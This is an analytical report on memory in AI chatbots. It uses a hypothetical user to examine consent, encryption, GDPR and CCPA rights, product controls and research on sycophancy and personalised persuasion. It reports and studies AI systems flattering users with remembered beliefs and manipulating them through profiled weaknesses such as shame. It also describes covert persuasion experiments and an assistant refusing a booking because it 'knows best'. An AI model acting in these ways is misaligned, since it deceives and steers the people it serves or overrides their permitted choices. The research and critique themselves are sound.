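Luka, the company behind the Replika chatbot, told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it stored personal data in encrypted databases. The encryption did not make up for the missing legal grounds for processing that data. The case is only modest evidence that encryption cannot replace a legal basis, because Luka could evidently decrypt the data to run the chatbot. No regulator has yet ruled on a chatbot memory whose keys exist only on users' devices.

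Encryption makes valid consent easier to get. If staff, reviewers and advertisers cannot read the profile, the company has fewer uses to explain, and the request can be short enough for people to read. Lena can also withdraw by destroying her key, without relying on the company to delete anything. A provider that relies on legitimate interests also has a better case when the effect on her privacy is small. But the provider would still need an exception for the diagnosis, and her husband would still not have agreed to entry 2.

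### Consent requests and tired users

If a service asked permission for every note it saved about a user and every use of that note, people would soon click "yes" without reading. The EDPB acknowledges this problem, which it calls click fatigue. Zhang and colleagues suggest holding each new note as "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects it, but they also warn that more control can bring more mental effort and privacy fatigue.

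This is a good argument against asking about everything, but a much weaker one against asking about the notes that matter most, because there are few of them. The 151 special category notes in Dash and colleagues' study came from about 35 of the 65 people. Asking only before saving such notes would have interrupted those people about four times each over at least three months of use, and would never have interrupted the other 30.

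That estimate is rough because GPT-4o's labels were unreliable. Software that fails to detect a sensitive note will not ask the user about it, and software that writes notes in the background has fewer natural moments to ask. But even three times as many requests would be fewer than the cookie banners many people see in a week.

Choosing by topic would take less effort still. Lena could decide once to allow health notes for recipes and refuse them everywhere else, and the service could remind her of the choice from time to time, as the EDPB recommends. But a general yes to health notes might also allow entry 6, so a service should ask separately before saving a guess.

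If people tire of consent requests, the default determines what happens to their data, and not saving sensitive notes is the least harmful default. Consent given out of fatigue also does not release the company from its other duties. According to the European Data Protection Board, even valid consent does not justify collecting data that the stated purpose does not require.

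## User autonomy and assistants that remember

Lena's assistant could use her profile to steer her even if only her own devices held the key, no note ever reached the wrong person, and she had explicitly consented to each kind of note after reading a clear explanation.

Autonomy is a person's ability to form her own reasons and act on them, which she can do with help from others. If Lena changes her mind because a friend points out a fact she had missed, she is still acting on her own reasons. If the friend changes her mind by making her feel guilty, because guilt usually works on her, the decision is less her own, even if it is a better one.

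Autonomy is separate from privacy and consent. A burglar who reads someone's diary and never mentions it violates her privacy but changes none of her decisions. A stranger on a train doesn't need her permission to offer her a good argument, and doing so leaves her autonomy intact. She can also consent, freely and with full information, to something that later weakens her judgement, as people do when they join a casino's loyalty scheme.

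### A perfectly private profile that works against her

An assistant could use its profile of Lena to pick the arguments that work on her. If she is hesitating over a paid budgeting service and the profile suggests that she gives in when she feels like a burden, the assistant might mention how relieved her husband would be. This would wrong her, because her husband's relief has little bearing on whether the service is worth its price, and she would probably discount the remark if she knew why the assistant made it. Good teachers and doctors also suit their arguments to the listener, but they choose ones that help the listener judge the question. The company that set the assistant's goal is to blame, since software has no obligations to anyone.

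The assistant also agrees with what Lena already believes. In the spring she wrote that her husband never listens, and every draft of the letter since then has started from that claim. This can happen without anyone intending it, and she may enjoy it. It still wrongs her if she wanted a second opinion, because she gets her own opinion back and mistakes it for independent support. If she had asked for encouragement, agreement would be much less of a problem.

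Finally, the assistant treats Lena as the person she was eight months ago. Her colitis has been in remission since the summer, but the assistant still shows her only jobs close to home. An old friend could make the same mistake without wronging her, because Lena would hear the assumption and correct it. She can't correct an assumption that shows up only as jobs missing from a list. The company wrongs her if it could easily have shown her the filter and didn't.

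### How a profile feeds agreement

Developers call unwarranted agreement sycophancy, and several teams have tested whether memory increases it. PersistBench, a benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues, includes 200 sycophancy cases. Each case pairs notes about an invented user with a question whose answer should not depend on that user's beliefs. A language model drafted the cases, and a search program repeatedly varied them to draw more sycophantic answers from three target models. The team tried the most effective cases on three other models, and people checked each of those cases for realism. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the team counted 3 or more as a failure.

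The median model failed 97.8% of the cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed 59%. Money questions had the highest average failure rate, at 99%, but there were only four of them. Without the notes, models failed substantially less often.

The search favoured cases that cause failures, as it did for the team's figure for irrelevant notes. Each model also answered three times and failed a case if any answer was bad. If answers are independent, a model that gives a sycophantic answer 72% of the time, which is still a high rate, fails 97.8% of cases under that rule (1 − 0.28³).

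*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how much a user profile increases inappropriate agreement. It counted only cases where the model went along with a claim it should have corrected or qualified. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages from invented users and had 14 models answer them with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of the wrong person made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile's content and not just on the extra text. Without any profile, the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%, which suggests that a user's choice of model matters more than whether it has their profile.

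Both earlier studies used invented people, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real chats from 38 American students. They had five models give personal advice with and without a memory profile drawn from those chats. With the profile, overly agreeable advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. The sample is small, but the direction of the effect matches the larger study.

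Models can be more likely to adopt a user's mistake when they see notes from an earlier conversation than when they see the conversation itself. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who voiced a plausible mistake in one conversation, and later asked the model the related question. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 1.6% of the time when it could see the whole earlier chat, and 40.2% when it saw only notes from the memory system Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science questions. For GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%, depending on the memory system.

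The team traces most of the problem to the step that writes the notes, which keeps the user's claim and drops the assistant's correction. Suppose Lena writes that her husband's silence proves he wants the flat, and the assistant replies that there could be other reasons. The note may record only her claim. When the simulated users had admitted their mistake, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, so it would help if Lena told the assistant she had changed her mind. Accurate notes also helped the models, turning 72% to 87% of initially wrong answers on moral questions into right ones.

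### Agreement with an earlier self

People rarely tell an assistant when an old fact about them is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't contradict the first, but the assistant should infer from it that suggesting a cycling route no longer makes sense. Similarly, if Lena wrote in October that "we" were choosing curtains, the assistant would need to infer that entry 2, on her separation, might be out of date.

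*STALE* contains 400 changes that make a fact outdated. For each change, models respond to a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, then a question that wrongly assumes it does, and then an ordinary request that depends on it. The best model tested got 55.2% right overall. Models often found the new information but failed to act on it. A later paper, *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026), presents a repair method that raised scores on this test from 0.686 to 0.736 but brought no gain on a harder set of cases.

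Some memory systems make an assistant more likely to follow a user's outdated preferences. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented users whose preferences had changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference 16% of the time when it had the full conversation. It did so 22% to 25% of the time with five memory systems, 41% with Mem0 and 49% with LightMem.

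The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Xiang and colleagues told the model to use memory cautiously, and its scores on tasks that needed memory fell by 13 to 21 points. Following up with "Are you sure?" usually made answers worse, apparently because the model defended its earlier answer. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the notes that closely matched the question. The strictest setting cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but the models then failed 97% of cases where memory should have helped, up from 20%.

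### Arguments fitted to one person

Experiments so far only weakly support the expectation that a chatbot would be very good at persuading someone after reading eight months of their worries.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for political positions with almost 77,000 British adults, who rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. Some chatbots received the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it, and some had extra training on such data plus nine facts such as age and party. Personal data increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average and never by more than 1. A chatbot with no special strategy moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to pack in facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

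*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a much larger figure, from a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which personal data raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. That increase in the odds would raise a 50% probability to about 64%. The experiment compared GPT-4 with personal data to human debaters without it, so some of the gain may come from the model's skill as a debater.

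In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more donations than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals written for the wrong sort of person did worse than both kinds. An appeal based on an outdated profile might therefore persuade Lena less than a generic one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

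One experiment suggests otherwise. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In half the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements and an instruction to adapt its tone to the person's apparent state. People moved towards its position in 53% of those conversations and 26% of the others. The sample is very small, and the design cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the instruction. Still, these measurements are closer to Lena's situation at three in the morning than a list of demographic facts is.

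Most of these studies gave the system a few facts about each person and tested a single conversation. Ireri expects influence to grow when a system has the details people volunteer over months, which is plausible but hard to test. The closest attempt to study long-term use is the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). After 3,160 American voters had used a new chatbot for four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against the person's view.

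The experiment did not isolate the effect of personalization. Its main lesson is that an assistant's influence on an issue depends on the issue coming up. Even after the team added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the people it was trying to influence never saw a mention of basic income. Lena has less of this protection because she brings up her debt, her job and her marriage herself, week after week.

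*MERIT* (2026) already describes a system much like the one in the thought experiment. It is a memory for insurance sales conversations that stores how persuadable each customer is, which strategies worked and how the customer negotiated. It uses the earliest 80% of a customer's conversations to build a library of what to try next. The customers are personas, not real buyers.

Overall, the evidence suggests that Lena should worry more about the assistant's instructions than about how much information it has about her. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of shoppers picked a sponsored product when a chatbot had instructions to persuade them, compared with 22% when the products only appeared in search results. A profile adds to the danger mainly when the company already wants something from her.

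### Dependence and the cost of leaving

Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) is the most direct test of whether a chatbot's memory makes people dependent on it. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations in one group, a description drawn from a survey in another, and nothing in a third.

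Memory did not detectably make people feel closer to the chatbot, weaken their confidence in their own abilities or lead them to accept more impossible suggestions. All three groups felt closer to it as the days passed. The memory group accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions, by about a sixth of a standard deviation, but the team had not planned this analysis in advance.

People in both the memory and no-memory groups also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, so memory is probably not the cause. Akbulut and colleagues suggest, however, that a chatbot that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and so replaces people more easily. The null results also deserve some caution because Google sells an assistant with memory, the study lasted only five days, and the team sized it to detect effects nearly twice as large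 as the one on plausible suggestions.

Trust in an assistant may grow more on some tasks than others. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a record of good answers made an assistant more persuasive only when people got feedback on those answers. Lena gets feedback on recipes when she cooks and eats them, but hardly any on the letter or the debt plan. If the trust she gains from the recipes carries over, she will rely on the assistant most for the letter and the debt plan, which are harder for her to check.

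Ireri reports that a lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that ChatGPT's memory "stockpiled intimate personal details" to build a psychological profile that kept him engaged. She adds that it is hard to establish a causal link between memory features and harm.

Lena may also stay without feeling attached, because leaving is a nuisance. Suppose a rival assistant would save her ten minutes a month, but she would need three hours to teach it what the old one has stored. She would be worse off for the first 18 months, so she stays, and each new note adds to the time she would need to switch. To account for this burden, Velez and colleagues asked people who already used AI to bring a handoff document written by their old assistant.

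Being able to leave an assistant matters for autonomy because it is a check on bad influence. If Lena notices that the assistant has started to push paid services, she can switch to another, but only if leaving is bearable. Encryption does not make leaving easier, and it may make it harder if only one company's app can decrypt her profile and the app does not let her export it.

### What memory can do for autonomy

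Memory saves Lena from repeating some details about her diet, but repetition is much harder for some people. Someone who types ten words a minute with an eye tracker takes six minutes to repeat a 60-word description of her needs. If the assistant remembers it, she can spend those minutes on what she wanted to do.

A person with memory loss may need the assistant's notes to keep to her decisions. She might decide on Monday, for good reasons, not to lend her brother money, and by Thursday have forgotten the decision and the reasons. An assistant that reminds her of them lets her act on her own judgement. But she is also the user least able to notice a false or outdated note, so the assistant needs to keep her notes more carefully than Lena's, perhaps by letting a trusted relative check them, which would reduce her privacy.

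Longer projects need continuity too, and people differ in what they count as a project. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants lasting help with recipes but asks about travel only in passing, and Bob, who is planning a honeymoon and asks for the occasional recipe. The team simulated 20 such users over 15 to 20 months. Memory systems with limited space kept much more of what mattered when they had information about which conversations belonged to a long project, but the automatic methods the team tried for identifying those conversations brought only small gains. Asking users may work better, and it would also leave the decision to them.

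### When a reminder becomes manipulation

An assistant that remembers can also hold people to goals they chose, and this is where help and manipulation are hardest to tell apart. Suppose Lena planned to repay 250 euros a month, then asks the assistant to book a weekend away for 600 euros.

| What the assistant does | Why | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes that 600 euros is more than two months of repayments, then offers to book | She set the goal | Helpful |
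| Asks what her husband's lawyer would think | The profile shows that shame works on her | Manipulative, even though it serves her goal |
| Keeps quiet about the debt | The company earns money from the booking | Manipulative if she counts on it to mention the debt |
| Refuses to book | The company thinks it knows best | Overbearing, but open |
| Cites a plan she gave up in September | The note is out of date | A mistake, and a wrong if it continues after she objects |

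The first two replies use the same profile for the same purpose. In the first, the assistant uses it to pick a fact that bears on Lena's decision, while in the second it uses the profile to find a weakness and influence her through it. A reasonable test is whether Lena would still accept the influence if she knew why the assistant chose it. She would probably not mind the sum but would resent the remark about the lawyer.

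A warning label does not settle whether a user would accept an influence on reflection, because people can know about an influence, dislike it and still give way to it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, telling shoppers in advance that the chatbot would promote certain products lowered the share who picked one by only 5.7 percentage points, a statistically insignificant drop. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested a chatbot campaigning for a policy, found that disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion. Wei and colleagues found that a chatbot with access to body signals lost most of its advantage in rated persuasiveness once people knew about the sensing, but there was no clear change in how far their opinions moved. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could also explain the change in ratings.

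Suppose Lena had told the assistant in the spring, "Shame me if I try to spend money." The remark about the lawyer would then be a method she chose, much like giving a friend her credit card to look after. But now that she wants the weekend, she disagrees with her own rule. The rule should probably stand until she cancels it, and she should be able to cancel it whenever she likes, perhaps after a day's delay that she also chose. The assistant should ask again when her circumstances change, because instructions, like facts, can go out of date.

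Good intentions are not enough either. The assistant might use entry 6 ("probably depressed") to try to persuade her to see a doctor, and give her plain figures because she prefers plain answers. That seems fine if the figures are true and she can see that a guess about her mood prompted them. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A company that trained its assistant to persuade people for their own good could end up with one that misinforms them.

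## What control users have in current products and law

Lena's rule from the spring, "Shame me if I try to spend money", is hers only as long as she can find it, change it and cancel it. The same goes for the six entries in her profile. User-controlled memory is memory whose contents, uses, lifetime and location the user can inspect and decide. Lena can test an assistant for it by asking whether it gives her seven powers:

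1. Refuse: can she use the assistant without memory, or without certain kinds of note?
2. See: does the service show her everything that can shape an answer?
3. Correct: if she goes back to her husband and changes entry 2, does the next answer take account of it?
4. Delete: does the assistant stop using a fact she has removed, and does the company get rid of it?
5. Limit: can she let her illness shape recipes but not job applications?
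6. Move: can she take the profile to another assistant in a usable form?
7. Verify: can she, or someone independent of the company, check that the other six work?

A control called "forget" or "delete" can still leave information behind. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, describes telling Gemini to forget a note about two cats. Gemini could no longer answer how many cats there were, but it remembered that Ellis had made a change regarding cats. If Lena removed entry 6 ("probably depressed") and the assistant remembered a change regarding depression, she would have deleted very little.

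### Five assistants compared

The table's entries for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini come mainly from the companies' own instructions. The Copilot entries come mostly from the *FORGETMENOT* audit and the Siri entries mostly from *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* (Ahmed, 2026), so the evidence for both is weaker.

| Power | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot | Siri in iOS 27 |
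| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | On for most users | On for individuals; sensitive topics off | On; linking Gmail or Photos is a separate choice | On | Off until the user joins a beta |
| See | Summary and sources, neither complete | List of all topics | Summary by category, officially for US subscribers | List, with large gaps in the audit | Often names the app it is searching |
| Delete | Whole summary at once; chats, files and linked apps separately | One note or all notes; chats separately | Edit the summary; no single delete option | All notes at once; chats separately | The original message, email or photo |
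| Verify | Outside tests of its answers | Outside tests of its answers | Outside tests of its answers | Outside tests of its answers | The phone checks Apple's server software |

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also offer ways to correct, limit and move a profile.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Type a correction or highlight the wrong text | Edit a topic or tell Claude in a chat | Edit the summary or type an instruction |
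| Temporary chats | Create no memories; the user decides at the start whether they can use old ones | Stay out of memory and chat history | Google keeps them for 72 hours and does not train on them |
| Separate memory spaces | Project-only memory | Each project has its own memory | Personalization off for a single chat, where available |
| Export | Chat history file | Chat history file that includes memory, or a copy of the notes | Account data export |
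| Import | By hand, as a request to remember | Paste into an import box (experimental) | Paste notes or upload chat files, in some regions |

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT does not pass the second test. The memory summary can omit details, and the "Sources" that sometimes appear under an answer may not show every factor behind it. Deleting one fact completely can mean checking five places: the summary, the saved memories, the chats (including archived ones), uploaded files and connected apps. Deleting Lena's six entries could therefore take up to 30 checks.

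Users also cannot easily limit how ChatGPT uses their information. With memory on, it may use remembered details, such as dietary preferences in OpenAI's example, to improve a web search. If Lena asks for a restaurant, part of entry 1 could end up in a search query. Turning memory off does not stop OpenAI from using some context for safety in "rare, high-risk situations".

Claude has the most careful default for sensitive notes, saving them only if the user opts in. A notice appears each time it saves one. Older versions of the mobile app cannot show the notice, so Claude does not save sensitive notes there. If the user later turns the setting off, Claude removes the existing sensitive notes. But one switch covers health, race, religion, politics and gender identity together. Anthropic writes that when a user resumes memory after a pause, "both your memory and sensitive topics memory will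 be on". This may apply only to people who had opted in before, but it is worth checking the setting after resuming memory.

Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that Gemini's new Memory summary sorts details into categories such as relationships and work, and lets users see a history of changes. That history might explain why Gemini retained the edit about the cats. Officially the feature is for adults in the US who pay for a Google AI plan, but both Keverenge and Ellis could open it on free accounts outside the US. The summary appears only in English, so people who chat in other languages, as Ellis did when mentioning the cats in Afrikaans, have to check a translation.

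According to Ellis, clearing everything from Gemini requires turning off Memory, deleting the chats and turning off the setting that saves activity. Removing a fact that came from a linked app requires both disconnecting the app and deleting the chats. In instructions from March 2026, Google explains that if Lena only disconnects Gmail, Gemini might still find the fact in an old chat, and if she only deletes the chats, it might find the fact in Gmail again. If she deletes the email itself, Gemini may take days to reflect the deletion. Google is stricter than OpenAI on advertising. It states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and will say so clearly if that changes.

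Unlike the other four, Siri looks through the user's messages, emails and photos when a question calls for it, according to Ahmed. It does most of the processing on the iPhone and sends harder requests to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Lena's main control is therefore over the originals. If she deletes an email from her husband's lawyer, Siri presumably can no longer find it, but she may need to keep the email.

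### Taking a profile to another assistant

Moving a profile to a rival assistant would weaken the lock-in that comes from having taught one assistant for months. If the transfer worked well, Lena could teach the rival in minutes instead of three hours.

Anthropic added a memory import tool to Claude in March 2026, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt for users to paste into their old assistant. The prompt requests a list of every memory, in the user's own words where possible, and confirmation that the list is complete. The user then pastes the answer into Claude, which stores it as separate notes. Google's tool for Gemini works in much the same way.

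Importing is weak because it relies on the old assistant to write the list. In the *FORGETMENOT* audit, assistants gave only partial lists when asked what they remembered. The import prompt is longer and more precise, so it may do better, but an assistant's claim that its list is complete doesn't prove that it is.

A file of the full chat history, which ChatGPT and Claude let users download, is more reliable, but it gives the new company everything in those chats. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* states that Google saves imported chats in the user's activity and uses them to improve its services, which includes training. To let a second company know her diet, Lena would also give it eight months of drafts to her husband.

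Details can also be lost during an import. Anthropic warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, so Lena's job hunt would probably carry over, but her preference for recipes without seeds might not.

In April 2026, Google's instructions excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK from imports, but Google has also announced the tools for the UK in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. If the European exclusion still applies, Lena would have to paste her notes into an ordinary chat and ask Gemini to remember them.

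Import tools bring in rivals' customers, so companies have more reason to build them than to make leaving easy. Google titled one of its announcements *Make the switch*. Moving a profile leaves the original in place, so Lena would still have to delete it. Anyone who opens the exported file can read it, however the profile was encrypted before.

### Keeping the memory with the user

A local-first design, such as the solstone journal, keeps the main copy of the data on the user's own device. If Lena also runs the model on her computer, she can open, edit and delete the files herself, and no provider has a copy. But she must make her own backups and accept the limits of a small model, and anyone who gets into her computer can read the journal.

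The maker, sol pbc, also sells processing in an enclave, and *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) lists that service's remaining gaps. The server keeps state from each journal's recent prompts until newer work replaces it or the machine restarts. A second cache, for pictures, does not separate one user's journal from another's. The device does not check AMD's list of revoked certificates, so it could accept a chip that AMD no longer trusts. In November 2026 an older version of the server software with two known security flaws was still in use while journals updated.

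In the same post, sol pbc compares its service with those of Apple, Meta, Tinfoil and Privatemode, and rates its own ahead on two points and equal on five. This ranking deserves little weight because the company sells the service and chose the points. Its list of the service's flaws is more credible, since a seller has no incentive to invent flaws in its own product. No outsider has yet audited the design.

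A personal data store keeps a person's data separate from the apps that use it. The best-known design is Solid, started by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. Lena would keep entry 1 in her own online store and let the assistant read it when she asks about food. She could withdraw that permission later, or change assistants without moving her data.

But an assistant has to read a note to use it, and the store cannot stop the provider from keeping a copy. Lena would still need an enclave or a legal promise to prevent that. Chatbot companies would also have to support the design, which gives them less hold on her as a customer because she can take her profile anywhere. By contrast, Inrupt, which Berners-Lee co-founded to develop Solid commercially, earns more if the idea spreads.

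### Access, correction and portability

Lena has several of the seven powers as legal rights, regardless of what the settings menu offers. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, she can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about her and demand to know why the company uses it, who receives it and how long the company plans to keep it. The right covers inferences, including entry 6. It has worked at least for chat logs, which participants in Dash and colleagues' study obtained this way.

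Loomba and Leong point out that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and up to date (Article 5) and gives people a right to correct it (Article 16). Correcting entry 2 is simple if Lena is living with her husband again. Entry 6 is harder, because a company could argue that "probably" makes it an accurate record of a guess. Article 16 also lets her add a statement of her own, but asking for erasure would be more promising, because the company probably had no valid ground for storing a guess about her health. Gemini users can request a correction or object through Google's help centre, or through "Report legal issue" in the menu under an answer.

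Article 20, the right to portability, entitles Lena to receive her data in a machine-readable format and to have one company send it directly to another where that is technically feasible. It covers only data she provided, and only if the company processes it by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. EU regulators count data observed from a person's use of a service as provided, but not what the company infers, so Lena's messages qualify and entry 6 does not. Entries 1 to 5 are harder to classify, since the software wrote them but largely from her words. A company that relied on legitimate interests as the legal basis for its memory would not have to give her a portable copy, though she could still get an ordinary one under Article 15.

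A Californian in Lena's position would rely on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which applies to businesses above a certain size. It gives residents the right to know what a business has collected about them, receive it in a portable form, and correct or delete it. Loomba and Leong note that the CCPA also covers inferences that a business uses to build a profile of someone. A business can therefore have the same legal duties for a guess about a person's mood as for something the person typed. In 2022 California's attorney general took the view that the right to know extends to inferences a business has generated itself, which would include entry 6.

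California also runs a platform, DROP, that lets residents send one deletion request to many data brokers. These companies sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, so the request would not normally reach a chatbot company where the person has an account.

Regulators have done less to apply these rights to memory. The Garante's Replika decision dealt with minors, legal grounds and the information given to users, but did not decide whether users could see or correct what the app remembered. In 2023 the Garante also required OpenAI to let people correct or erase false statements about them, but this concerned text ChatGPT generated, not notes it kept. *FORGETMENOT* recommends that regulators treat long-term memory as subject to existing access and deletion rights. Those rights very probably apply, because a note about a named user is clearly personal data. It is less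 clear what a company has to hand over, for example whether a search index counts.

If only Lena's devices had the key to her encrypted profile, the provider could answer her access request only with ciphertext. The app would have to let her read, correct and export the profile. Encryption can also limit search. Anthropic turns off searching past chats for business customers who manage their own encryption keys.

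### What binds now and what people have proposed

In the US, dozens of civil society groups have endorsed the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model law published by the Consumer Federation of America. Zweifel-Keegan lists the privacy questions it raises, including whether companies may use personal data for purposes beyond the conversation, whether users may get their own chat logs, and whether inferences may be used for advertising. The list also includes whether a chatbot may classify a user's personality without an express request, and who, including governments, may buy or receive the logs.

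The question about classification is most relevant to entry 6, an assessment of Lena's mood that she never asked for. The answer to the question about logs depends on whether they include the hidden processing that Zweifel-Keegan describes, in which the system retrieves its notes. If a law gave Lena access only to the visible chat, she would see that the assistant recommended undemanding jobs but not that it had read entry 6 first.

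Most other American proposals address safety. Zweifel-Keegan counts dozens of state chatbot bills, few with specific privacy rules. Two federal proposals, the GUARD Act and the Safeguarding Adolescents from Exploitative Bots Act, focus on young people and would do little for an adult who wants to see her profile. The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for minors.

| Rule or practice | Status |
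| --- | --- |
| GDPR rights of access, correction, erasure and portability | Binding in the EU |
| CCPA rights to know, correct, delete and receive a portable copy | Binding on larger businesses, for California residents |
| People-First Chatbot Bill | Model text; no force unless a legislature adopts it |
| GUARD Act and Safeguarding Adolescents from Exploitative Bots Act | Federal proposals |
| Notices at storage and disclosure of all data that shapes answers | Recommendations from researchers |
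| Project memory, import tools, public software logs and paid audits | Mostly voluntary |

Even when a feature is voluntary, a company that breaks a published promise about deletion can face a deception claim under US or European consumer protection law. But it can usually withdraw the feature, as long as it still honours the rights in the first two rows.

### Who checks the memory

Outside researchers, paid auditors and regulators each see a different part of the system. *FORGETMENOT*, by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and the University of Alabama, took about 400 hours of data collection, with 732 conversations per assistant. The team plans to release its software and test data, which would let others repeat the audit when a product changes. This kind of audit doesn't need the company's cooperation, but it measures only what the assistant can be made to reveal. If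 ChatGPT stops answering a question about Lena's colitis, the auditors cannot tell whether the record is gone or the assistant has learned to refuse.

Public software logs and enclave reviews can show which code is running and how well it is protected, but not what it stores about users. An attested program could still record that a user is probably depressed, so the enclave reviews by Trail of Bits and NCC Group don't replace a test of the memory itself. Data protection authorities can go further than either firm because the GDPR lets them demand access to a company's records and premises.

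*FORGETMENOT* (2026) asks companies to show a short notice whenever they store something, stating the kind of information, why they are storing it, how long they expect to keep it and the risks. It also asks for consent for riskier kinds of memory, and possibly a password or PIN to open them. A separate PIN would help protect Lena if her husband picked up her unlocked phone, which none of the encryption arrangements did. Claude's notices for sensitive topics are a step towards the first request, though Anthropic does not describe them as including a purpose or an expiry date.

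The team wanted regulators to require disclosure of all information about a user that can influence the assistant's later behaviour, opt-in controls, and deletion that stops a fact from being used. Disclosure is easy for saved notes but much harder when the assistant can search old chats, because any sentence from eight months of chats might shape an answer, and a complete disclosure would be the entire history. A list of what the system retrieved for each answer would be more useful. ChatGPT's "Sources" and Gemini's "Your saved info" label are steps in this direction, but OpenAI's is incomplete, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini may show its label by mistake.

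### Settings as a burden

Lena has to act to use any of the seven powers. She has to know that a setting exists, find it, read a list and do it all again after the next redesign. Anthropic gives three menu locations for Claude's memory, depending on the user's version. Few people will keep up with this. Most people in the survey by Malki and colleagues did not know that they could opt out of training. A company can point to a well-designed settings page and leave users responsible for anything they failed to change. *FORGETMENOT* similarly criticizes privacy policies that leave users to protect their own information.

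One remedy is to leave memory off until users turn it on. Of the seven products with memory that *FORGETMENOT* lists, only the one from Mistral, a French AI company, does this. The objection is that many people want memory but would not turn it on, because of the same inertia that now leads users to leave it on. Someone who types with an eye tracker, for example, would benefit greatly from memory but might never find the setting.

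Both sides are right about inertia, so it matters which mistake is easier to notice. A user who would benefit from memory finds out that it is off the second time she has to explain her diet, but one who would object to a note about her mood may never learn that it exists. This favours strict defaults where a hidden note could do harm and looser ones elsewhere. Entry 5 (short, plain answers) could be on from the start, but entries 1 and 6 should stay off until the user agrees to them.

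Claude's design is close to this. The first time Claude declines to save a health note, the user gets a notice, so someone who wants such notes does not have to find the switch herself. The design still depends on software to recognise a sensitive note, and the topics Anthropic names do not include debt. A default that asks too often would also bring back the fatigue that makes people click without reading.

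Some protections need no setting. If the law or the company made notes expire when their purpose ended, or barred their use in advertising, Lena would be as safe as a user who had studied every menu. Better controls mainly help with choices that differ from person to person, such as whether she wants career advice that takes her illness into account.

### Lena tries all seven on Claude

Suppose Lena has a paid Claude account with the current version of memory and has used it for her eight months of questions.

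She first looks at what she can refuse to let Claude save. Memory is on and sensitive topics are off, so Claude should not have saved her colitis or a guess about her mood. She likes this until she asks for recipes and has to explain her diet again. If she turned sensitive topics on, Claude would save notes on them from then on, but not from her old chats. The same setting also covers her religion, politics and mood, so she has to allow all sensitive topics or none.

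She can see her profile by opening the list of topics, which covers her separation, debt, job hunt and preference for short answers. According to Anthropic, the list contains everything Claude remembers. Claude can also search her old chats, which the list does not cover. It links to any chat it uses, and she can turn the search off separately.

A user who is back together with her husband corrects the note about their separation, and the change applies to every later conversation. Her old chats still describe the separation, so if a search brings one up, Claude could again assume they are separated.

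Then she finds a job and deletes entry 4. That removes the note, but the chats about her job search remain until she deletes them too. Anthropic may then take up to 30 days to clear the chats from its systems.

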